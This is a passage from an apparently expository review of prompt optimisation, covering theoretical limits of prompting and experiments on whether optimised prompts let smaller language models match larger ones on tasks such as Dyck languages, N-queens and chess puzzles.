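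Now suppose that the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that does so 80% of the time. No sequence of flips can convey this, because mostly tails suggests the first coin, mostly heads suggests the second, and an even split suggests a fair coin, which is neither of the two. In the experiments, full fine-tuning and LoRA brought a transformer to ideal performance on this task, but no prefix did, including prefixes of learned vectors.

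A prompt in English has an advantage here because it can state that there are two coins. According to the theory, whether that helps depends on whether the model has learned to use such statements, and so on what its training data covered. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage is hard to know for the leading models. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) points out that the best prompt can also differ from one trained network to another, so even a complete theory of the task would not remove the need to search for that prompt.

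A counting argument also shows how instruction length limits what an instruction can change. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, and one token each for the instruction, question and answer, there are ten possible instructions but 10¹⁰ ways to assign an answer to each question. The weights determine which assignment each instruction produces, so changing the instruction can produce at most ten of them. There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-token instructions, enough to produce every assignment, but only if the weights map each instruction to a different one.

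### Proofs that a prompt can specify almost anything

In *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), Qiu, Xu and colleagues constructed a single transformer that can compute anything a computer program can, given the right prompt. The prompt is itself a program, in a tiny language with commands to move along two tapes of 0s and 1s, write a digit, jump to another command or stop. They chose the transformer's weights so that it carries out these commands. They assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that puts all attention on the highest score.

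Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. This is compatible with their earlier result, because they chose weights for which the attention pattern never has to change. They did soften the earlier paper, however, changing its description of prefix-tuning from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning to "potentially less expressive". *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), like the 2024 proof, relies on a purpose-built network, in this case one with eight layers and an unusual activation function in the first.

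These existence proofs show that some set of weights would make prompting extremely powerful, but training on ordinary text need not produce those weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), however, proves that under certain assumptions about the weights of a one-layer transformer, there is a set of just two examples that no prompt of any length can make the model reproduce.

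Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a wide class of smooth functions. For each function, they calculate a separate prompt made of vectors, which makes the layer behave like kernel regression, a standard method that estimates a value by averaging known values at nearby points. Someone writing an instruction in words cannot choose arbitrary vectors, so the result is only weak evidence about text prompts.

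The best evidence from real models comes from Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They wrote a universal computer as 2,027 rules, each of which replaces two symbols with one or two others, and found a single system prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with 1,857 rules for a Llama 4 model. Like GEPA, their search used an automated process to revise the prompt based on the rules that the model had got wrong.

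Prompting can make an ordinary trained model, not built for the purpose, run any algorithm, given unlimited time and a program that feeds it the symbols in order. But someone must supply the algorithm as a long string of symbols, which the model works through a pair at a time. That is very different from solving a hard problem when asked in English. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves "programmability", meaning how easy it is to find a suitable prompt.

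### Finding the prompt, and how long it should be

Even if a perfect prompt exists, a search may not find it. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that finding the best prompt would also solve the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, and an optimiser such as GEPA only needs to find a prompt that is better than the current one.

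Yu and colleagues also show that a sufficiently long prompt can make the output almost the same for every input. In the earlier example, one prefix token with a score of 10 took half the weight. A thousand such tokens would take 99.9% of it. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem for a particular model, and trained models can learn to give a user's question very high scores, so the result is no reason to avoid a page-long prompt.

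Their third result concerns how well a prompt's success on N sample items carries over to new ones. For prompts of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, the two success rates differ, with probability 1 − δ, by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

With 500 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 300 items and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 12.5. Success rates cannot differ by more than 1, so it guarantees nothing, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 4.7 million items. The bound is loose because it covers every possible string of tokens, including gibberish that happens to fit the sample. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* derives tighter bounds by accounting for how probable a prompt is as text. This may help explain why prompts written by a language model can generalise from a few hundred items.

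### How written reasoning changes the picture

A worker that answers immediately has a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it writes out its reasoning, it gets another pass through the network for each extra token it writes, and it can read its earlier results back from the text. Qiu and colleagues' transformer depends on this because it writes down each step of the program.

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers cannot do this for strings of every length without intermediate steps. A running tally makes the task easy. For 1011, the worker writes "odd, odd, even, odd", and each entry requires only the previous entry and the next digit. An instruction to keep a tally therefore lets the same weights compute something they could not compute in one pass. It also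 avoids the limit set by the fixed ratios in the first layer, because those ratios are fixed only for a given input, and each new entry changes the input to the next step.

Another of Yu and colleagues' theorems shows that a short prompt has little average effect on the probability of a much longer answer whose text is fixed. But when a worker generates its own answer, an instruction that changes the first line also changes the text the worker uses to generate the rest, so even a short instruction can have a large effect. The five-word instruction "Let's think step by step" more than doubled the score of Yang and colleagues' worker.

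More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. If a worker gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. An instruction to work step by step therefore helps a reliable worker much more, which is one reason to expect a capability floor. The instruction should help less if training has already taught the model to reason at length before answering.

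### A bound on the shortfall from training

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Align-Pro*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, compare prompt optimisation with training mathematically. A prompter, ρ, rewrites each input x as x′, and a frozen worker, π_F, answers x′. The benchmark, π*, is the same worker after ideal reinforcement learning. With J for average reward and ρ* for the best prompter, they prove that

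J(π*) − J(ρ*) ≤ r_max E[d_TV(π*(x), π_F(x))] + r_max E[d_TV(π_F(x), π_F(x′))] − λ E[D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref)]

r_max is the highest possible reward, and d_TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical output distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first term measures how far training would move the worker's answers. The second measures how much the frozen worker's answers change when a reference prompter, ρ_ref, rewrites the input. The last term, which is subtracted, reflects how far the best prompter has moved from the reference one, and λ is the penalty on moving. If r_max is 1 and the terms are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, prompting falls short of training by at most 0.35.

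The proof assumes that both methods maximise the same known reward and reach their exact optimum, but real searches and training runs stop short of it. The benchmark also penalises drifting from the frozen worker. It raises the probability of good answers the worker might already give, so it represents a fairly conservative kind of training.

The bound is also one-sided. A small value guarantees that prompting comes close to training, but a large value does not show that it falls far short. The bound does not necessarily shrink as the prompter improves. A lower λ gives the prompter more freedom to raise the reward, but the credit approaches zero as λ does, leaving only the first two terms. The first term is the useful part because it shows that prompting misses little if training would barely change the worker's answers. Trivedi and colleagues describe their method as "inherently limited"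 by what the frozen model can do.

### Where to expect large and small gains

In theory, a better instruction should produce large gains when the worker has the necessary skill but a plain prompt does not bring it out. The worker may answer in the wrong format, misread which of several plausible tasks is intended, or guess when it could work through the steps. Gains should also be large when the worker lacks information it could use, such as the facts about the search pipeline in GEPA's HotpotQA prompt. If a mid-sized model trails a larger one for these reasons, a better instruction could close much of the gap.

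Gains should be small when the smaller model lacks the skill, or has it so unreliably that it can't complete the steps in the instruction. In that case the larger model's advantage lies in its weights, and the smaller one probably needs training. The theory can't predict how large the gain will be in either case for a particular model, because nobody has a list of the skills it learned in pretraining. A failed prompt search is weak evidence that a skill is missing, since the search may have overlooked a prompt that works.

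## Experiments that set an optimised smaller model against a stronger one

Sayana and colleagues at Google Research give the clearest report of a smaller model overtaking a larger one. They trained their prompter policy to write instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the middle of three models in its family. The task, Dyck Languages, involves finding the first mistake in a record of bracket matching. They then gave instructions from the same policy to the smaller Flash-lite and the larger Pro.

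| Worker | Starting prompt | Prompt trained on Flash | Gain in points | Gain as a share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 | 9% |
| Flash | 63.0% | 91.0% | 28.0 | 76% |
| Pro | 72.5% | 80.0% | 7.5 | 27% |

Flash started 9.5 points behind Pro and gained 28, so the share of the gap closed is 28 / 9.5, or about 2.9. Flash also finished 11 points ahead of Pro when both used the new instructions.

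### What the winning prompt makes the worker do

Each line of the record names a bracket and gives the stack that results from it. A record can therefore be consistent with itself and still be wrong about the string. Suppose the string is `<[]{}>` and the record, after two preliminary lines, continues like this:

| Line | Bracket in the string | Bracket in the record | Stack in the record | Correct stack |
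|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `<` | `<` | `<` | `<` |
| 4 | `[` | `[` | `<[` | `<[` |
| 5 | `]` | `]` | `<` | `<` |
| 6 | `{` | `(` | `<(` | `<{` |

The first mistake is in line 6. Its stack is correct for the bracket listed there, so a worker that checks only whether each stack follows from the previous line will accept the line.

The optimised prompt tells the worker to check every bracket against the original string, so at line 6 it should notice that the record has `(` where the string has `{`. The prompt also tells the worker to keep its own stack, compare it with the one in the record, and report the first line where either the bracket or the stack differs. Keeping a stack is a running calculation, like the tally for parity. Flash could probably push and pop brackets quite reliably already, and the instruction got it to do so using the original string.

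Sayana and colleagues attribute the result to the prompt's warning not to trust the record. They contrast their prompt with GEPA's prompt for the same task, which raised Flash's score only to 79%. But GEPA's prompt also has the worker keep its own stack and lists a bracket that does not match the string as one kind of error. The prompts differ mostly in emphasis and layout. Since the researchers did not test the warning separately, the cause of the 12-point difference is unclear.

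### Results on the other tasks

The policy improved Flash's score on every task the researchers report.

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Prompter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages | 63.33% | 79.16% | 91.25% |
| Web of Lies | 52.50% | 67.50% | 90.12% |
| Disambiguation QA | 57.08% | 63.88% | 65.41% |
| τ-bench, retail | 73.91% | 82.60% | 91.30% |
| τ-bench, airline | 65.27% | 79.16% | 83.33% |

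In Web of Lies, the worker gets a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth. If Ann says that Bob lies, exactly one of them is truthful, so the statement amounts to "Ann ≠ Bob". The winning prompt has the worker translate statements into this notation and work along the chain from a person whose honesty it knows. As with the brackets, a fixed procedure solves the problem. Disambiguation QA, which asks what a pronoun refers to, has no such procedure. The policy's lead over GEPA on that task was only 1.5 points and not statistically significant. This fits the theory that instructions help most when the worker has the skills for a task but does not apply them in the right order.

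In τ-bench, the worker handles customer requests by calling tools that read and change a company's database. The scoring software then compares the final database with the correct one. Normally a second model plays the customer, and the worker has to ask for missing details. Sayana and colleagues instead put all the details into the opening request, such as the order number and what the customer would accept if the shop could not cancel a single item. This isolates how well the worker chooses and orders tool calls, but it also makes the task easier, so the scores are not comparable with published τ-bench results.

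The researchers did not run Flash-lite or Pro on any of these other tasks. The claim that Flash can outperform a larger model is therefore based only on Dyck Languages, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on more tasks and model families.

### How far to trust the comparison with Pro

Dyck Languages had fewer than 50 evaluation items. Sayana and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of ±13 points for Flash's starting score, or about 50% to 76%. Pro's starting score of 72.5% is inside that range, so the data do not establish that Pro was better to begin with. The share of 2.9 was calculated by dividing by the uncertain difference between these two starting scores, so it could easily have been 1.5 or 10.

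Flash's final lead is more secure. Its optimised score has an interval of about 85% to 97%. The scores for Flash-lite and Pro are all multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be on a 40-item test. With 40 items, Pro's interval would be about 59% to 86%, which overlaps only slightly with Flash's. Flash with an optimised prompt probably beats Pro with the starting prompt on this task, but by how much is uncertain. A language model had already refined the "zero-shot" starting prompt once, so its use does not weaken the result.

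The comparison is much less informative about the models' relative ability, because nobody trained a prompt for Pro. With the borrowed prompt, Pro scored 20 points below the maximum and 11 points below Flash. The worker's limit of 4,096 thinking tokens may also have held Pro back, because tracing a long string bracket by bracket uses a lot of tokens. The researchers did not test whether a larger budget would help Pro as much as a better prompt.

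Their evidence for a "capability floor" is also weak. They suggest that Flash-lite gained only five points because it lacked the reasoning ability to carry out the instructions. But five points on a 40-item test is two answers, and Pro, the strongest of the three models, gained only one answer more. Both models used a prompt fitted to Flash's mistakes, which could explain both small gains. Training the policy on Flash-lite's own mistakes would help distinguish poor transfer from lack of ability.

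*Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tests much smaller models and avoids the transfer problem. The models had to send each query to the right category and reject those that belonged to none. GEPA lowered the score of Qwen3.5 0.8B from 60.35 to 48.92, while a search over worked examples raised it to 67.79. A very small model may be able to copy a pattern from examples when it cannot follow a written instruction, but one model on one task is weak evidence for this.

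### When both models have optimised prompts

The experiments that introduced GEPA allow a fairer comparison, because Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts separately for Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini on the same six benchmarks. They report the two models in separate tables and do not compare them, so the shares below are calculated from their scores. GPT-4.1 Mini is the stronger model on average, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size, so outsiders cannot say how much larger it is than Qwen3 8B.

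| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, plain | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, plain | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 64.13 |
| Average | 45.23 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 65.22 |

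On average, optimised Qwen3 8B beats GPT-4.1 Mini with a plain prompt. The share of the gap closed is

(54.85 − 45.23) / (53.03 − 45.23) = 9.62 / 7.80 ≈ 1.23

If GPT-4.1 Mini also gets an optimised prompt, the same gain covers less than half the distance:

(54.85 − 45.23) / (65.22 − 45.23) = 9.62 / 19.99 ≈ 0.48

GPT-4.1 Mini gained 12.19 points from GEPA, more than Qwen3 8B did, so optimising both models widened the gap between them from 7.80 points to 10.37.

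The average also overstates how well the smaller model caught up, because it includes large gains on HotpotQA and PUPA, where Qwen3 8B was already ahead with the plain prompt. On the four benchmarks where GPT-4.1 Mini started ahead, Qwen3 8B closed about half the gap to GPT-4.1 Mini's plain-prompt score and a third of the gap to its optimised score. It overtook the plain-prompt score only on HoVer, and closed 34% of that gap on LiveBench-Math, 21% on AIME-2025 and 16% on IFBench. On AIME-2025, which consists of competition mathematics problems, optimisation raised Qwen3 8B's score only from 27.33 to 32.00, while GPT-4.1 Mini started at 49.33. An instruction could tell Qwen3 8B how to search for documents more effectively, but apparently did much less to help it solve hard problems.

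Even Qwen3 8B's lead over GPT-4.1 Mini's plain-prompt score depends on the version of GEPA. With the optional Merge step, Qwen3 8B averages 52.40, just below GPT-4.1 Mini's 53.03. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) points out that Agrawal and colleagues did not vary the settings to test their explanation for this drop.

The rerun of GEPA by Kassianik and colleagues supports the main pattern. They optimised prompts on the same six benchmarks for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and for GPT-4.1 Mini, and averaged three runs where the original reported one. GEPA raised Gemma's average from 38.5 to 51.4 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 46.1 to 64.5. Gemma's gain was 1.69 times the gap between its plain-prompt score and GPT-4.1 Mini's, but only 0.49 times the gap between its plain-prompt score and GPT-4.1 Mini's optimised score. Optimising both models again widened the difference between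 them, from 7.6 points to 13.2.

They also tested a narrower task, in which the worker reads a description of a software vulnerability and chooses the underlying weakness from 263 categories. On this task their own optimiser, FAPO, could change only the prompt. It raised the score of Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model built for security work, from 71.0% to 73.0%, and that of GPT-5 from 72.1% to 76.1%. With its optimised prompt, the small model beat GPT-5 with a plain prompt by only about seven of the 827 test cases, and it was three points behind once GPT-5 had an optimised prompt too. Most of the small model's competitiveness came from its weights, since it was only 1.1 points behind before optimisation.

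### Plain-prompt scores that understate the stronger model

GPT-4.1 Mini did better overall but started behind an 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA. Strict scoring probably explains much of this, since two short rules about the form of the answer produced most of GPT-4.1 Mini's improvement under FAPO. When a stronger model scores low with a plain prompt because of answer format, a smaller model can outscore it without reasoning as well.

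Small differences in set-up can change these baseline scores substantially. GPT-4.1 Mini's plain-prompt score on IFBench was 47.79 in the original GEPA experiments and 25.74 in the rerun. In the same rerun, the newer GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 42.7 across the six benchmarks with a plain prompt, below GPT-4.1 Mini and well below Gemma with an optimised prompt. Both OpenAI models had a limit of 16,000 tokens, but for GPT-5.4-mini that limit included its hidden reasoning. On the mathematics benchmarks it often produced very short or malformed final answers, which the scoring software rejected. It became competitive only with a limit of 24,000 to 28,000 tokens and a high reasoning setting. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did outscore GPT-5.4-mini in this rerun, but the result is of very little use to a developer because it depends on these settings.

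*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), a study at the business software company SAP, optimised instructions separately for five anonymised models from 2024, including open-weight models with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. These two models both scored 81.33% with the starting prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After optimisation, the smaller model scored 93.00% and the larger one 88.67%.

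Part of the smaller model's gain came from how it presented its answers, not from better mathematics. The scoring software took the last number in each answer as the result. In one example, the model correctly worked out that Tom had 91 trees but ended with "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", so the software read the answer as 10. The optimised instruction told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end, which is a real improvement for anyone whose software reads answers this way.

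With the starting prompts, the 123-billion-parameter model beat the small one only on sorting requests into types, and trailed it on a test of science questions and two sets of customer queries. Optimisation put the large model ahead on one of the customer tasks, which required the model to act as a consultant. The large model rose from 60.47% to 71.28% on that task, and the small one from 61.15% to 66.89%. Across all eight datasets, the order of the five models before optimisation only weakly predicted their order afterwards, with an average rank correlation of 0.23 (1 would mean an unchanged order and −1 a complete reversal). Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat their searches, so some of the reshuffling is probably noise, but they make a good case for optimising every candidate model before choosing one.

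Companies can also change a hosted model without changing its name. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for spotting invented citations, tested two Claude models in May and again in September with the same prompts, settings and test items. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 83.0% to 89.0% for Opus 4.7 and from 82.7% to 89.3% for Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet overtook Opus. Comparing a newly optimised small model with an old score for a larger one could therefore give a result that is wrong by several points.

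### A claim of matching models eight times larger

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, report that better prompting lets small models reach accuracy "comparable to models 8× larger". They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on the N-queens puzzle, in which a player places N chess queens on an N by N board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The models saw a board with all but one queen in place and had to name the column for the last one. Each model answered 200 puzzles with a plain prompt and 200 with a longer one, which the researchers designed themselves, without an automatic search. The longer prompt stated the rules, gave a procedure for checking each column, fixed the answer format and included worked examples.

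| Model | Plain prompt | Longer prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3% | 83.8% | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.5% | 88.2% | 57.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 96.4% | 38.6 |

The headline figure comes from what Xu and colleagues call the effective parameter ratio:

EPR = N_equivalent / N_actual

N_actual is the number of parameters in the small model. N_equivalent is the number that a model with the plain prompt would need to match the small model's score with the longer prompt. The paper's estimate of the ratio of N_equivalent to N_actual for Gemma 3 12B is 8.5, which implies that a model with about 102 billion parameters would score 88.2% with the plain prompt. But the 120-billion-parameter model in the same paper's experiment scored 57.8% with that prompt.

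The figure does not follow from their formula for plain-prompt accuracy either. They fitted a line in which accuracy starts from 0.12 and rises by 0.078 with each doubling of model size:

accuracy = 0.12 + 0.078 log₂ N, with N in billions

Setting accuracy to 0.882 gives log₂ N ≈ 9.8, so N is about 870 billion and the ratio is about 73. This estimate is not credible because it extends the line to a model seven times larger than any Xu and colleagues tested. They do not explain how they arrived at 8.5, and their data do not support it.

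The puzzle is also easier than it looks, because queens that do not attack one another must all stand in different columns, so N − 1 of them leave exactly one column free. If the first three queens on a 4 by 4 board are in columns 2, 4 and 1, the last must go in column 3. The worker only has to find the missing number and can ignore the diagonals, which makes the puzzle a weak test of the spatial reasoning that Xu and colleagues want to measure. There is also some doubt about their error analysis. Any wrong answer that names a column on the board must put two queens in the same column, yet they class 80% of errors as diagonal violations and only 13% as column violations.

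Their scores are still useful because every model received both prompts. With the longer prompt, Gemma 3 12B gained 2.1 times the gap between it and GPT-OSS-120B on the plain prompt. When GPT-OSS-120B also used the longer prompt, Gemma closed 0.88 of the gap. The difference between the two models shrank from 27.3 points when both used the plain prompt to 8.2 when both used the longer one, whereas in the GEPA comparisons it grew. GPT-OSS-120B's gain was limited because its score with the longer prompt, 96.4%, was close to the maximum. The longer prompt also spelled out a method that the larger models may have partly known. Removing the checking procedure from it lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 24.9 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.1.

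Optimised prompts can also improve a strong model on tasks where its accuracy is well short of perfect. *GFlowPO* (2026) tested its own prompt optimiser and GEPA with GPT-4.1 on six reasoning tasks, chosen because the model's plain-prompt accuracy left room for improvement. Average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 76.8% with GEPA and 77.5% with the new optimiser. Whether optimising both models narrows the gap therefore depends partly on how much the stronger one can still improve on the task.

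Xu and colleagues also use the name *PRIME* for a system of cooperating agents, including one to reason, one to check and one to decide when to backtrack. The system raised average accuracy from 26.8% to 93.8% across 86 tasks. Its method includes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, so this much larger result is not evidence of what instructions can do for a frozen model.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these comparisons use models that their developers have since replaced. Google has replaced Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3.5 and later models, Qwen3.5 has succeeded Qwen3, and OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-4.1 Mini. Newer models may follow a plain prompt better, which would leave less for an optimiser to fix, but they may also carry out long instructions better.

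The most direct recent test is *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), which covers two sizes of DeepSeek-V4, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and MiniMax M3. The models read rulings of the German Federal Constitutional Court and identified the kinds of argument the judges used to interpret a law, such as arguments from its wording, history or purpose. A legal expert provided the starting prompt, and GEPA searched for an improved version for each model.

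| Model | Expert prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 79.2 |

The scores are average F1 over seven yes-or-no tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, fell further behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite caught up with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and passed it by a negligible margin.

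Several factors limit what the drop for DeepSeek-V4-Flash can show. The test sets were small and the confidence intervals wide. GEPA ran on its lightest budget and optimised accuracy, while the table reports F1, so a prompt could improve accuracy but lower F1. The expert prompt was also a much stronger starting point than the one-line seeds in the original GEPA experiments, because it already contained definitions and worked examples, the sort of information an optimiser would otherwise have to discover.

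Newer models still gain different amounts from prompt optimisation, and this can change their ranking. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored lower than two other models on a set of chess puzzles before optimisation, but higher than both once all three had optimised prompts.

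## Experiments that change the worker: model strength and transferred prompts

An optimised smaller model can catch an optimised larger one only if its gain exceeds the larger model's by enough to close the gap, and results so far are mixed on which gains more. Optimising both models widened the gap in the GEPA experiments and narrowed it on the N-queens puzzle. Researchers can study the question more directly by changing the worker while keeping the task and the optimiser the same. They have also tested prompts optimised with one worker on another. If such a prompt still helps, it probably contains guidance about the task and not just corrections specific to the first model.

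### Smaller gains on larger models

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran EvoPrompt on several sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. In one task, SST-5, the worker rates a film review on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Optimisation raised accuracy by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 5.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call this inverse scaling and report similar trends in sorting news stories, summarising chats and simplifying sentences.

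The percentages appear to be relative increases, not percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500. This exaggerates the fall in gains slightly, because the same gain in points is a smaller fraction of a higher starting score, but it can't explain a tenfold drop. Noise is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with three optimisers, and its SST-5 score before optimisation was 56.4%, 55.6% and 57.6% in the three tests. That two-point spread is larger than any gain that followed. It is safer to conclude that the largest models gained almost nothing than to trust the exact percentages.

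The starting prompt for news stories was "Identify the category of the text", followed by some examples of categories. The winning prompts for the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models both instructed the worker to identify the main topic of "the news article". These two winning prompts contain the same information, so any difference in gain must come mostly from the workers. Zhou and colleagues think that a small model benefits from being told that the text is a news article, while a large one can infer this without being told.

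This explanation fits EvoPrompt better than GEPA. EvoPrompt recombines and rewords prompts and keeps those that score well, without examining the worker's errors. Its prompts were one or two sentences long and gave the worker little information that it could not infer. GEPA's prompts can include facts about the surrounding system, which a strong worker needs as much as a weak one.

DeepSeek-V3 also got 44% of the SST-5 items wrong, but a better instruction may be able to correct far fewer than that. Many of the errors are probably disagreements with human raters over whether a review is negative or very negative, and rewording the question will not settle them.

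### Eight workers on the same chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The researchers split 1,118 puzzles from the chess website Lichess evenly between optimisation and testing. They ran six optimisers on eight workers, three times each, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimiser model wherever a method needed one. Each puzzle requires one to five moves. The worker receives each position separately, with a list of the legal moves, and solves the puzzle only if it finds every move. Every search started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

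| Worker | Starting prompt | Best optimised score | Gain in points | Best optimiser | Optimisers that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | 5.90% | 0.06 | SIMBA | 4 of 6 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | 9.30% | 2.03 | GEPA | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | 10.44% | 1.97 | GEPA | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | 12.28% | 0.65 | GEPA | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | 16.28% | 1.79 | GEPA | 0 of 6 |
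| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | 33.87% | 7.57 | SIMBA | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | 31.72% | 0 | none | 4 of 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | 32.74% | 0.84 | SIMBA | 3 of 6 |

SIMBA compares a worker's successful and failed attempts, then adds a rule or a worked example to the prompt. It does not work with Jev, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text.

Gains were small at both ends of the table and largest for Flash Lite, near the top. One model is weak evidence of a peak, but the results clearly do not fit a pattern of gains falling steadily as workers get stronger. The four workers with statistically significant gains were Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite. Across all combinations of worker and optimiser, 14 of 47 gains passed the researchers' test, compared with about two expected by chance.

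Optimisation also lowered the average score in 16 of the 47 combinations, and in four more the optimiser returned the original prompt every time. The worst result was Luna's fall from 31.72% to 23.20% with BootstrapFewShot, which adds worked examples that the worker has solved but does not search for the most useful set. A related optimiser that scores several sets of examples before choosing one kept Luna's original prompt. The simplest way to avoid such losses is to compare the new prompt with the old one before using it.

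Flash Lite started more than five points behind both Luna and Muse and finished ahead of them, even though the researchers ran the same six optimisers on all three. Its gain was 1.4 times its initial gap to Luna. It finished 2.15 points ahead of Luna, which is fairly large compared with the variation between runs. Its lead over Muse was only 1.13 points and could be due to chance, since both scores varied by about a point from run to run. The table also slightly overstates every worker's score, because it shows the best of several optimisers, chosen by test score.

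No worker came close to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55.40% of the puzzles with the starting prompt. Flash Lite closed 26% of the gap. The gap doesn't only reflect the models' weights, because the researchers ran Flash on a medium reasoning setting and Flash Lite on a low one. Flash produced 944 tokens per move, compared with 14 for Flash Lite. The fixed part of the request also required workers to answer with a move "without reasoning or labels", which discouraged the step-by-step work that instructions often bring out. A search that could change this instruction might have closed more of the gap.

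The same settings may explain why Luna and Muse gained so little despite failing two thirds of the puzzles. Luna produced about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse about 8,200, so their reasoning probably already covered the checks and captures that an instruction would suggest. But GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku, Qwen and DeepSeek answered in 12 to 15 tokens, like Flash Lite, and gained far less than it did. A lack of written reasoning was therefore not enough by itself for an instruction to help much.

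### Better moves or fewer illegal ones

With the starting prompt, 4.9% of Flash Lite's moves were illegal, although it was given a list of legal moves. A prompt that only fixed this would raise the score without improving the model's chess. The researchers do not report illegal moves on the puzzles after optimisation, so the size of this effect can only be estimated.

If illegal moves were equally common in easy and hard positions, and legal replacements were right as often as the worker's other moves, removing every illegal move would multiply Flash Lite's success rate by 1/0.951, or 1.05, on one-move puzzles and by about 1.11 on two-move puzzles. It solved few longer puzzles, so its overall score would have risen from 26.3% to between 27.7% and 29.1%. That would account for 1.4 to 2.8 of the 7.57 points.

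Even that is probably too generous. Flash Lite's best prompts contained no extra instructions about format. When the researchers used the best one in games against the chess engine Stockfish, illegal attempts rose from 5 in 278 to 10 in 267. Jev can choose only legal moves, so its entire two-point gain came from choosing better ones.

One of Flash Lite's winning prompts adds three solved positions to the original sentence, and the correct move in all three gives check. Puzzle solutions often begin with checks and captures because these force the opponent's reply, so the examples may have prompted Flash Lite to look for such moves. Optimisers that only added examples raised its score to 32.4% and 33.2%, almost as high as SIMBA did, while GEPA's long written instructions reached only 27.0%. Much of the largest gain in this benchmark therefore came from examples rather than written instructions.

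The gains were mostly on easier puzzles, because a worker has to get every move right to solve a puzzle. If its accuracy on each move rises from 40% to 50% and the moves are independent, its solve rate rises by 10 percentage points on one-move puzzles but only about 2 points on five-move puzzles (from 1% to 3%). Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen improved on most of the individual moves in longer puzzles, but rarely enough to solve the whole puzzle. Their new prompts also did not clearly improve their play against Stockfish.

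### Weak workers and weak optimisers

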